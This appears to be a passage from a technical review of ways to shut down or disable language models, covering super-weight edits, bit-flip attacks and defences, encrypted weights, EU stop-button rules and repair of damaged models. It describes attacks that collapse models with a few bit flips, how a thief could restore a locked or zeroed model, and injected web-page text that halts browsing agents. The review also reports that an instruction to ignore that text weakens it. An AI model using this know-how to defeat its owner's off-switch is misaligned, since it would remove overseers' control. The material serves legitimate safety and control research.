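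Liu and Chen tested RADAR, an earlier defence that checks the weights while the model runs. It keeps a short signature for each group of weights, 512 in this test, and suppresses the whole group when the signature no longer matches. That response can do more harm than the flips. When the researchers flipped a random 0.03% of the weight bits, perplexity rose above 100 in every trial with RADAR, compared with at most 3.4% of trials without any defence. A group of 512 8-bit weights has 4,096 bits, so it received about 1.2 flips on average, and the chance that it received at least one was

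1 − (1 − 0.0003)^4096 ≈ 71%

RADAR was probably suppressing much of the model. Few real machines would have so many random flips at once, and the researchers say the test doesn't measure how well RADAR detects flips in general. When the flips were chosen to do damage, RADAR protected several models better at first, but all eight still exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 100 flips.

Suppressing a group of weights would be especially risky if it contained a super weight, because the defence itself could make the model collapse. Reloading the group from a clean copy would be safer, but the operator would have to keep that copy where an attacker couldn't reach it.

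Liu and Chen's own defence, which spreads large activations across many entries, reduces the fragility itself. It multiplies the activations by a rotation matrix Q and rotates the weights to match:

x · W = (x · Q) · (Qᵀ · W)

The result is the same apart from rounding. But when a single activation of size a is spread evenly over n entries, each entry has size a/√n. An activation of 400 spread over 4,096 entries would put 6.25 in each, so an error in any one weight would do far less damage.

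Eight models had failed after 2 to 18 chosen flips. With this defence, six of them stayed below a perplexity of 100 even after 100 flips, and the other two exceeded that level only after 79 and 99. On four models, the defence added less than 0.6% to storage, 5% to 14% to the time needed to read a prompt, and up to 10% to the time needed to generate each token. But it protects only the 8-bit weights in the main matrices, and Guo and colleagues caused some of their collapses by flipping bits in the parts that 8-bit models keep in BF16. Das and colleagues report that *AttentionBreaker* got past other existing defences for transformers.

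### Can a robust model still have a switch?

Error correction doesn't interfere with an owner's switch, because it accepts whatever the owner writes. An integrity check would treat an emergency edit as damage unless the owner also updated the record it compares the weights against. A digital signature lets the check accept the owner's change and reject a stranger's, because only someone with a private key can approve new weights, while anyone can verify the approval.

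But if the software already refuses to run weights the owner hasn't approved, the owner could disable the model without the tiny edit by withdrawing approval. The signature check also protects only machines that enforce it, and a thief would remove it.

Spreading a model's sensitivity across many weights conflicts more directly with having a switch. If no single weight is essential, setting one to zero does nothing, whether the owner or an attacker does it. Liu and Chen found that reproducing a particular one-bit collapse in a protected model took thousands of bit changes. That would be very difficult for an attacker who has to cause each flip by hammering memory, but trivial for an owner who can write to the memory. The owner could just as easily overwrite the whole model. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes in BF16, which a modern graphics card can overwrite in under a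 second.

The strongest reason to remove the fragility is that it saves the owner less than a second but could determine whether an attacker who can flip only a few bits succeeds. Removing it would mainly hurt owners who want to lock their models with a small key. LLA, for example, depends on outliers and works less well on models that lack them.

A trapdoor is more likely to survive, because the owner builds it in deliberately instead of relying on a natural weakness. Rotation leaves the output of each matrix almost unchanged, so the altered queries and keys should still overflow, although rounding the weights to 8 bits might prevent the overflow. Liu and Chen did not test their defence on a model with a trapdoor. Error correction would help protect the trapdoor from accidental flips.

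### The objection to hidden triggers

A trapdoor that halts the model on a secret phrase could also be misused, without any hardware attack. Anyone who learned the phrase could halt the model, and so stop other people from using it, by typing the phrase or perhaps by hiding it in a web page or document the model was going to read. A leaked lock key, by comparison, lets strangers use the model.

The phrase is also likely to leak, because each use reveals it to anyone who records the prompts. If the owner sent it to a stolen copy, the thief could read it and use it against the owner's customers. The phrase is harder to change than an ordinary password because it is built into the weights. To replace it, the owner would have to build a new trapdoor and send new weights to every customer.

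The harm is limited because each halt stops only one response and an operator could filter out the leaked phrase. But customers who ran the model themselves would need to know the phrase to filter it, and telling them would spread the secret.

The fullest industry version of this objection is NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which concerns chips, not models. David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer, wrote it in August 2025, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The company was under pressure from two governments. Chinese regulators had summoned its executives over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports, and a US lawmaker had proposed that AI chips should verify their location and face restrictions on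 starting up.

Reber argues that a kill switch built into a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who gained control of the switch could shut down every system that relied on the chip, and NVIDIA's processors run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI models. Reber cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government built-in access. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the access itself undermined users' trust. Reber prefers several layers of protection, so that no single failure can bring down a system.

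Reber accepts some remote-control features, such as wiping a lost phone, because they are optional and the user controls them. By that standard, an operator may install a switch for a model on its own machines, and a customer may agree to a trapdoor in a licensed copy. A secret trapdoor in weights that anyone can download would not meet the standard, because the people who run the model would neither know about it nor consent to it.

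NVIDIA has a commercial interest in opposing controls that could complicate its sales, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. A bigger weakness is that the argument applies less well to models than to chips. Reber calls a hard-wired switch a permanent flaw, but an owner can fairly quickly replace a model's weights on its own machines. Released copies are more like chips, because the owner can't recall them.

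Supporters of chip controls want to stop smugglers from taking AI processors to China, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* explains. They can reply that verifying a chip's location differs from being able to shut it down remotely, and that a control doesn't have to be secret. Outside experts could examine a published design, which would answer part of the complaint about backdoors. Software companies already hold keys, such as those that approve automatic updates, that could do enormous damage in the wrong hands, and they guard those keys rather than stop offering automatic updates.

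Supporters of a switch could add that having no switch is also risky, because a dangerous system might keep running. The strength of that argument depends on what the model does. A false shutdown of a chatbot is a nuisance, but a false shutdown of a model used in a hospital could delay someone's treatment.

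## The case for disabling models outside their weights

A model's weights do nothing until a computer loads and runs them, so whoever controls the computer, the file that stores them or users' access can stop the model without changing its weights. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, compare an AI kill switch to an emergency-stop button or a nuclear reactor's safety rods. Both stop a process from outside, so nobody has to first work out what has gone wrong inside it. How well this works for a model depends on who holds copies of its weights.

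### Shutting down a model on the operator's own machines

An operator that holds every copy of a model can close accounts, stop the program, go back to an earlier version or delete the files. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, describes these as controls that a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. An operator that still has these controls needs a reason to edit the weights instead.

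Speed isn't a good reason to disable a model by editing its weights, because anyone who can write to a running model's memory can usually end the program just as quickly. Someone also has to find a suitable weight before the edit and check afterward that the output has collapsed.

Undoing an edit could bring a model back slightly faster than reloading it, since restoring one number is almost instant. *CryptoTensors* reports that Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, loaded from an ordinary file in 8 to 21 seconds, depending on the software. Few operators would care about those seconds after a shutdown serious enough to need an emergency switch.

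Access controls make a partial shutdown easier. An operator can block one customer, or stop the model from sending emails while letting it answer questions. An edit that makes the model collapse can't be that selective, and locks that withhold a single ability are still experimental.

The better argument for an edit is that it could be a second safeguard. Operators often use software that automatically restarts a program when it stops, and if the model's file contains the edit, the restarted model will still be broken. But moving or deleting the file would have the same effect. A backup is also most useful when it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main method, and an operator locked out of its servers by an intruder couldn't edit the weights on them either. Cutting the power or the network connection would be a more independent backup.

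The main drawback of a weight edit is that the damaged model keeps running. Other software may act on its output, especially if the answers still look valid. Stopping the program that runs the model avoids this and leaves the weights intact for anyone investigating what went wrong.

### Withholding the key to a customer's copy

When a model runs on a customer's machines, the developer can encrypt the whole model file and control who gets the key. In December 2025, researchers at Huawei and two Chinese universities described *CryptoTensors*, which they designed to do this with the file format that many language models already use.

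A model file contains hundreds of tables of weights (Qwen3-32B has 707). The format encrypts each table with its own random key, then encrypts those keys with a master key that isn't in the file. The names and sizes of the tables stay readable, so existing software can still navigate the file. The file also contains the owner's conditions for using the model, and a digital signature shows whether anyone has changed them.

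When the customer starts the model, the loading software checks the signature and requests the master key from a server called a key broker. The software sends the broker information about the machine, and the broker either releases the key or withholds it. To disable the model, the owner would set the broker to withhold the key, and the customer could not load the file again.

The software needs the key only when it loads the model, and it then keeps the decrypted weights in memory, so a running copy keeps working after the owner withdraws the key. The owner could limit this delay to 24 hours by requiring a daily restart, which for Qwen3-32B would take less than two minutes, or about 0.1% of the day. But a customer who wanted to keep the model could refuse to restart it, unless protected hardware enforced the rule.

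The table compares this method with a lock that changes a few weights.

| | Whole-file encryption | Lock on a few weights |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief learns from the stored file | The names and sizes of the tables | Nearly all the original weights |
| What is in memory while the model runs | The complete working model | The complete working model, unless protected hardware applies the key |
| Extra time to load Qwen3-32B | 86 to 104 seconds | Almost none expected |
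| Effect on the speed of writing text | None noticeable | Very small in the designs that report it |

Encryption protects a stored file much better than a lock does, because a thief can't repair encrypted weights by fine-tuning. While the model runs, a lock can protect it better than encryption if protected hardware applies the key. An owner could protect the model both in storage and while it runs by decrypting the weights only inside protected hardware, as in NVIDIA's design.

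Better software could remove most of the loading delay that encryption adds. Encryption raised the loading time for Qwen3-32B from 21 to 108 seconds in one program and from 8 to 112 in another, but most of the increase came from copying data. In a test on a single table of about 300 megabytes, decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds. At that rate, decrypting the whole model would take about 12 seconds.

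An owner could also encrypt only part of the file. The researchers mention super weights as a reason why protecting a small part might be enough. Encrypting a random 10% of the tables in an 8-billion-weight model added only about 5% to the time it took to save. They measured time and memory but didn't test whether a thief could rebuild the missing tables, so partial encryption may have the same weakness as a small lock.

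Nobody has shown that this system works as an off-switch. The researchers assume that the key broker is secure and leave a full demonstration of how it would work with the format to future research. A site with no outside connection would need its own broker, which the developer couldn't reach in an emergency. Tse and colleagues think encrypted weights and keys held in graphics processors are promising, but note that nobody has demonstrated them on the largest models.

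### Why nobody can recall a released model

Once a developer has published a model's weights, none of these controls affect downloaded copies. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is no way to roll back every copy. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but more determined people can find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere.

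If the developer of an open-weight model replaced the public file with a broken one, the change would affect only people who downloaded the model afterwards. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model would keep the old file. Repairs have the same problem, because users have to choose to install them, whereas a company that hosts a closed model can correct a fault for everyone at once.

A legal order to recall a model doesn't ensure that every copy stops running. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act. The developer could comply by taking down its own files, but copies that people had already downloaded would still run. Licences are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which people in China allegedly used for military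 purposes even though the licence forbade it.

Control over machines still helps with disabling the largest models. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 1.6 trillion weights takes up 800 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Many users would have to rent machines, and the company that owns them could shut the model down. Tse and colleagues see hosting sites and the businesses that run the models as the main remaining points of control. Control at these points wouldn't stop a government or a large company with its own data centre, or anyone using a small model.

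The last dependable chance to stop an open-weight model therefore comes before its weights are published. According to the same guide, which Z.AI co-wrote, the company released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, and a wider group then used it through Z.AI's service. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Until then, it could have stopped the model by ordinary means.

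Theft removes that choice. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, though Fireworks AI has since confirmed that intruders reached incomplete weights. Bengio and colleagues also warn that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, and that some protections, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years. Theft is the weakest point in the case for relying on access and machines, because the owner of a stolen model no longer controls either. A built-in lock or trapdoor has the advantage here, unless the thief can remove it.

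### Stopping other people's agents with text on a web page

Lee and colleagues tested a way to stop harmful AI agents, which are language models that browse websites and take actions on them. The method needs no access to the model or its machine. They put text on a web page to persuade the agent to stop. Their test, KILLBENCH, first appeared in November 2025, and they have since updated it with 2026 models.

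They gave agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal details or looking for weaknesses in a website. Each request used one of ten known tricks for getting past a model's safety training. The researchers added the stopping text to the second page that the agent visited, then recorded whether it stopped immediately. Because some agents refused the request before seeing the text, the main measure leaves those trials out:

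halt rate = share of all trials halted by the text ÷ (1 − share already refused)

If an agent refused 20 of 100 requests by itself and the text immediately halted 40 of the other 80, the halt rate would be 40/80, or 50%.

The table shows the average halt rate for each kind of text, in percent. The last column shows how often an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed legitimate tasks when the same text was present.

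| Text on the page | Harmful tasks halted | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7 |
| AutoGuard, a hidden message found by automated search | 47.1 | 22.0 |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46.3 | 0.8 |
| Warning that cites computer-crime laws | 22.6 | 1.6 |
| String of characters optimised on another model | 3.7 | 48.4 |

The best single result was 98.1%, for AutoGuard against an agent that used xAI's Grok-4.3 and could process images. The average across all four kinds of text was much lower, ranging from 46.2% for GPT-5.2 to 8.9% for Google's Gemma 4. AutoGuard's rate fell to 16.4% when the agent had instructions to ignore such messages. Anyone running a harmful agent could easily add that instruction, so the method is least effective against people who expect it.

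An agent based on a version of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed ignored the legal warning almost every time, but AutoGuard still stopped it in 39.5% of trials. The researchers suggest that removing the training changes how a model responds to its user, but not how it treats text that looks like a developer's instruction.

The false stops would make the method hard to use on an ordinary website. Suppose that all visiting agents used GPT-5.2 and 1 in 100 were harmful. Out of 10,000 visits, AutoGuard would immediately halt about 50 of the 100 harmful tasks, but it would also cause about 5,600 legitimate tasks to fail. The researchers suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or account settings. That would reduce false stops, but legitimate agents use those pages too.

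Halt rates would probably be lower in real use, because every agent in the test that reached the second page received the text. Outside the test, an agent might never visit the page, or its software might remove the message. The researchers ran each combination only once, and they measured whether agents stopped, not how much harm this prevented. As with a trapdoor phrase, the user can start the agent again. Lee and colleagues describe action by the company that runs the model as reliable, but a website owner cannot take that action.

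### The stop function in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The developer can build this into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to implement. What the law requires depends on what is appropriate and proportionate.

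This requirement does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing-industry association. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU cited delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance as reasons for making changes.

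Article 14 applies to the whole system, which may include databases, other software and machinery as well as a model, and it doesn't mention weights. Making the model incoherent might leave those other parts running. If a model controlled a factory robot, for example, a stream of exclamation marks from the model could leave the robot holding a heavy load or repeating its last movement. A weight edit could be one step in a legal stop procedure, but something outside the model would still have to stop the robot safely.

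## Does the effect hold across model families and sizes?

A weight edit is useful as an off-switch only if it works on the model the owner wants to stop. Yu and colleagues found super weights in all nine models they examined, starting with Llama-7B, but all were dense models from 2024 or earlier. Later tests on other models have had mixed results, partly because researchers used different methods to find the weights.

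### The 2026 replication

In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues at Amazon Web Services set a few weights to zero in ten models. They used positions they credit to Yu and colleagues in five models, and chose two of the largest weights in the down projections in the other five.

| Model | How they chose the weights | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Published positions | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
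| OLMo-7B | Published positions | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | Published positions | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Published positions | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Published positions | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Size | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3 → 82.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Size | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5 → 74.9 |
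| Llama-3.2-1B | Size | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3 → 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Size | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8 → 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Size | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9 → 85.8 |

Zeroing the published weights sharply raised perplexity in all five models, but OLMo-7B kept most of its ARC-Easy score. Both can be true because ARC-Easy, like most of the tests on Llama-7B, only compares the probabilities of fixed answers. Suppose the intact model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 0.5%. If the damage divides both by 4,000, the right answer still scores higher, even though the model would now almost never write it.

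Subramanian and colleagues also suggest that OLMo-7B held up better than OLMo-1B because it is larger. But Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are about the same size as OLMo-7B, and both fell to chance performance. A simpler explanation is that Subramanian and colleagues zeroed only two weights in OLMo-7B, although Yu and colleagues had listed four.

### Five null results

Zeroing the largest weights in the other five models did almost nothing. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse "does not universally apply to all LLMs". That may be true, but these five results are weak evidence for it, because a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is a super weight. Removing 7,000 of Llama-7B's other large weights had lowered its accuracy by only about one point. A super weight matters because it multiplies an unusually large activation, so Yu and colleagues searched for spikes in the numbers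 entering and leaving each down projection.

The replication provides evidence that a weight's magnitude is a poor guide to whether removing it will damage the model. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at about 1.20, was harmless, even though they are larger than those in OLMo-1B, at about 0.83. The paper's appendix states the conclusion more cautiously, limiting it to weights found by magnitude.

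The obvious check is to zero the two largest weights in a model known to have super weights and see whether it collapses. The paper is unclear about whether this was done. According to its methods section, the researchers chose OLMo's weights by size, but according to its results table, they used the published positions.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result for Llama-3.2-1B in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. They searched the model for activation spikes and found four super weights. When they removed those weights, the model answered a simple equation with meaningless repeated fragments. It still solved the equation when they removed randomly chosen weights instead. They show only one example, but Mao and colleagues provide independent support. All four weights are in the same column of one down projection, which has 8,192 columns. Mao's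 group derived mathematically which column should dominate the spike and got the same one.

The number of weights removed may matter too. Qin and colleagues found that masking four neurons made the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B collapse, but masking any three of the four did not. In the 1B model, each of the four super weights feeds a different output of the down projection. If those outputs are the four critical neurons, Subramanian and colleagues might have done little harm even by zeroing two actual super weights.

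Searching by spikes takes little compute. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B in minutes on one graphics processor, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so an owner would still have to zero the candidates to find out which ones matter.

### A family that seems to lack the weakness

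The null result for Gemma 2 may be genuine. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) tried a larger edit on several model families in *House of Cards*. They found the largest entries in the intermediate vector of an early feed-forward layer, then zeroed the rows of weights that produce them. This removes the large activation itself, whereas zeroing a super weight stops the down projection from passing it on.

The Llama models lost much of their accuracy when the researchers zeroed the rows that produce three entries of one layer's intermediate vector, and Mistral-7B broke down at five. The effect varied with size among the Phi-3 models, which the researchers tentatively attribute to differences in training. Gemma 2 barely changed however many rows they zeroed, and it still worked when they zeroed all the weights in both matrices that produce the vector.

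Oh and colleagues point to a difference in design. Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each feed-forward part before adding it to the residual stream. The squares of a normalized vector's n entries add up to n, so

largest possible entry = √n

For a vector with 4,096 entries, the limit is 64, apart from a learned scaling factor. Spikes in other models reach several hundred or more.

Google's first-generation Gemma models lacked this resistance. Qin and colleagues masked three neurons in the original Gemma-7B, and its perplexity rose from about 10 to more than 10^21. The two groups altered the models in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a design change can remove the weakness from a model family.

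A model that withstands the removal of weights won't necessarily withstand other edits. Guo and colleagues reduced Gemma-3-12B, from the next generation, to 0% on two tests by flipping one bit. An owner whose model has no super weight might therefore still find a bit that disables it. However, Wang and colleagues found very few such bits in Gemma-2-2B.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a September 2025 blog post for Ceramic AI, Wesel tested whether single weights are as important in mixture-of-experts models. Wesel looked for places where one activation above 50 entered an expert's down projection and another above 50 left it. All four models had candidate weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently when Wesel zeroed them.

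Qwen3-MoE still scored above chance on a sample of 570 MMLU questions. Wesel gives the same explanation as for OLMo-7B, since this test also compared only the four possible answers.

At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its reply immediately. Wesel got the gibberish by raising the temperature, which makes the software choose improbable words more often. Ending every reply immediately would suit an off-switch, but Su and colleagues saw the opposite in a model of the same type. It repeated itself after they removed the super weights, and when they disabled the experts containing those weights, it continued until it reached the maximum length.

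Wesel suggests that Qwen3-MoE is different because of how Alibaba trained it. Developers usually penalise a mixture-of-experts model for sending too many tokens to the same expert. Alibaba measured the balance between experts over a whole batch, while the other models' developers measured it over small parts of a batch. Qwen3's experts could therefore specialise more, which might leave some of them indispensable. Wesel did not test this, because it would require expensive training runs. With only four models, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. The search may also have missed some super weights, since large spikes remained in the three models that kept working.

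The study by Su and colleagues (ICLR 2026) suggests that this kind of concentration is common. They looked for "super experts", meaning experts with extreme outputs in the layers where spikes form, and then made each model skip them.

| Model | Super experts | Average score (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 → 55.0 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 → 4.0 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
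| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 → 43.9 | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 → 49.4 | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 → 1.8 | 3.33 → 5.18 |

Skipping the same number of random experts made almost no difference. The scores for reasoning models come from harder tests, including competition mathematics and coding, so they are not directly comparable with the other models' scores.

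DeepSeek-R1 is almost the reverse of OLMo-7B, because its perplexity barely rose while its scores fell nearly to zero. Perplexity tests a model on text that someone else wrote correctly, but a reasoning model has to build on thousands of tokens of its own, and one bad step can ruin the rest. If each token had a 0.1% chance of derailing the answer, the chance of getting through 5,000 tokens would be

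0.999^5000 ≈ 0.7%

On one mathematics problem, the damaged DeepSeek-R1 soon began repeating the word "the".

Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite clearly survived, with average scores of 49.4% and 43.9%. Oh and colleagues also found that Mixtral got worse but did not break down completely when they zeroed 50 sets of rows in one expert. It appears to be the same expert, allowing for different numbering.

Even if few tokens use a super expert, the damage from disabling it spreads to other tokens through the first one. Su and colleagues found that Qwen3's router strongly favours the super experts for the first token, whatever the text. Later tokens then give that token a large share of their attention, which fell by about 90% when the super experts were disabled. In DeepSeek-R1, half of the ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token.

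Skipping an expert is a much larger change than zeroing a weight. Three experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B together contain about 14 million weights. For that model, Su and colleagues also showed that removing three weights, one in each super expert, was enough to make its output repetitive. Wesel identified the same three experts, and they were also the same in four versions of the model at different stages of training. Su and colleagues did not report removing single weights from Mixtral or either DeepSeek model.

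### Designs that shrink the spikes

Developers have good reasons to get rid of extreme activations, which make models harder to compress and can cause numerical errors during training. One method is gated attention. An attention head has to divide all of its attention among the available tokens, even when none of them is relevant, and models often put the excess on the first token. A gate gives the head another option by multiplying its output by numbers between 0 and 1:

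gated output = output × σ(x · W)

Here x is the current token's vector, W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the gate is close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested attention gates on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights. The largest activation, averaged over the layers, fell from 1,053 to 94, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The model also predicted text slightly better, so developers may adopt gates for reasons unrelated to fragile weights.

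The gate's values have to vary with the input text. When they were the same for every input, the average peak fell only to 471. Sun and colleagues also found that fixed gates did not suppress the spikes.

The 2026 review *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cautions that a 15-billion-weight model is not representative of what companies now deploy. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found spikes in all 12 public models they examined. The models had between 1.2 billion and 397 billion weights and included Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has gates. These hybrid models use ordinary attention in only some layers. The other layers use a form that needs less computation and compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The spikes typically appeared just before the ordinary attention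 layers. In smaller models that the researchers trained themselves, gates made the spikes much weaker but did not eliminate them.

The remaining spikes can still affect accuracy. In six small hybrids, the researchers deleted the four largest activations before every ordinary attention layer, and average accuracy fell by 22% to 64% of its original level. They had to intervene at every such layer because, when the layers are far apart, a spike largely disappears after one and forms again before the next. Zeroing one early weight might therefore remove only one of several spikes, though nobody appears to have tried it.

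None of these studies zeroes individual weights in a gated model, so it isn't clear whether super weights disappear when the spikes shrink. Removing a super weight from a gated model would probably do less damage, because the super activation it produces would be smaller.

Further training can also make a model less dependent on a few weights. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B while randomly switching off its critical weights, often at first, then less and less. When they later zeroed the rows behind the top three entries, the model still averaged 72.7% on five tests. A copy fine-tuned in the usual way fell to 40.3%, about chance. The method worked well with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, but much less well with LoRA itself, where the average was 47.7%. A customer who trained a model this way, perhaps just to improve it, could end up with a copy that the owner's edit no longer disabled.

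### The largest models tested

Researchers have tested much larger models with large edits than with tiny ones.

| Change | Largest model tested | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit flipped | Qwen3-14B | 0% on MMLU | Guo and colleagues |
| Three weights zeroed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Repetitive output | Su and colleagues |
| Three neurons masked | Qwen2.5-72B | Perplexity rose from about 10 to 22,400 | Qin and colleagues |
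| Five rows zeroed in each of two matrices | Llama-3.1-405B | Average score fell from 81.3% to 38.1% | Oh and colleagues |
| Ten experts skipped | DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) | Average score fell from 75.6% to 1.8% | Su and colleagues |

The Llama-3.1-405B result shows that size alone doesn't protect a dense model from small edits. Random guessing would score 40% on those five tests, so the model lost essentially all the ability they measure. The edit changed about 160,000 weights, only 0.00004% of the total, but nobody seems to have checked whether changing one or a few would have been enough.

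The evidence on edits to individual weights covers only models with up to about 30 billion weights. The largest version of DeepSeek's V4 is more than 50 times that size and uses a mixture-of-experts design, for which the results are less consistent.

None of these studies covers a closed frontier model. Outsiders don't have access to the weights, and no developer appears to have published a test. A developer could run one with fairly little effort, since looking for spikes requires no training and it could try each edit on a spare copy of the model.

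## Can repair or fine-tuning bring the model back?

An intact spare copy of the model makes it safe to test an off-switch, but it is also the easiest way to undo one. Anyone who has the copy can load it in place of the altered model, and they don't need the whole file. In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) fully restored a model after a bit flip by copying back only the table of weights that contained the flipped bit.

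The missing value may also be available elsewhere. Many companies build their models by fine-tuning a public one. LoRA can do this by training only the attention matrices, which leaves the super weights unchanged because they are in the down projections. If the owner later zeroed one of them, anyone could look up its old value in the public model. Even if there were no public copy, someone who knew which weight had changed could in principle try all 65,536 possible BF16 values.

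Some reliability software would undo the edit automatically. *LM-Fix* (2025) describes a system that detects and repairs bit flips in a running language model. According to Karamat and colleagues, it uses up to 5% more memory to store extra data about the weights, then calculates the correct values from that data instead of reloading the model. Unless the owner turned the software off first, it would treat a deliberate edit as a hardware fault and repair it.

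Repair is harder for someone who has only the disabled copy. That could be a customer with no backup after the owner edited the installed model, or a thief who stole a locked model.

### Retraining a damaged OLMo-1B

An independent researcher zeroed one super weight in OLMo-1B, which has about 1.3 billion weights, and then tried to repair the model on a laptop. The edit raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. The model completed a sentence about where Tokyo is by saying it was in the ocean, then began repeating itself.

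The researcher left the existing weights alone and trained a correction to one row of the down projection, the row that had contained the super weight. A row has 8,192 entries, so the correction was about 0.0006% of the size of the model. After 400 training steps, with two passages of text in each, perplexity was down to 25.2 and Tokyo was back in Japan. Measured by the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, the correction undid most of the damage:

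share of damage undone = (7.97 − 3.23) / (7.97 − 2.86) ≈ 93%

On the same scale, restoring the super activation by hand in Llama-7B had undone only about a tenth of the damage.

The training repaired the model without restoring the original number. It spread the correction over tens of entries, which together were nearly three times as large as the original row and pointed in a mostly different direction. When the researcher kept only the 16 largest entries, the model became much worse again.

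However, this experiment doesn't show that anyone can repair a model from the damaged copy alone, because the researcher trained the correction to bring the damaged model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary closer to the intact model's at each token. Anyone able to do that could just use the intact model. The researcher also knew which row to repair. The reported results were perplexity and a few sample answers, with no scores on standard tests.

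Ordinary text could replace the intact model in training, since it also shows which token should come next. It provides much less information, with only one right answer per token, and the experiment didn't include it. But there is good reason to expect some success, because zeroing one weight leaves more than a billion others unchanged. The model still stores nearly everything it learned, and training only has to make that knowledge usable again, which took 800 passages in the experiment.

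It may matter that the correction covered a whole row. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of an intact OLMo-1B, its ARC-Easy score fell from 60.7% to about 25%, which is chance, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down projections raised the score to 64.2%, and applying LoRA to those matrices raised it to 68.8%. The researchers conclude that training the most important weights alone breaks their relationship with the weights around them.

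Training a single missing weight back might still work, because the collapse probably came from changing many large weights at once. Subramanian and colleagues count up to thousands of weights as super weights, whereas Yu and colleagues list two for this model. The training changed the selected weights by about 8% on average, and Yu's group had found that modestly increasing real super weights slightly improved a model.

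### Repair without the original weights

Karamat and colleagues also tried to repair models without a clean copy. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, and they multiplied that result by a factor a:

new x = x + a · (result of the layer)

One repair method scales one layer at a time by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4 and measures how much the model's error changes. The error changes much more when the scaled layer contains a badly corrupted weight, which shows where the damage is. Scaling that layer down then limits the harm. A bit flip had cut one of Llama-3.2-3B's scores from 61% to 3.2%, and this method brought it back to 51%, recovering about 83% of the loss.

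Scaling down a layer's output helps when a weight has become too large. It is unlikely to help when the owner has set a super weight to zero, because it can't restore what that weight contributed to the output.

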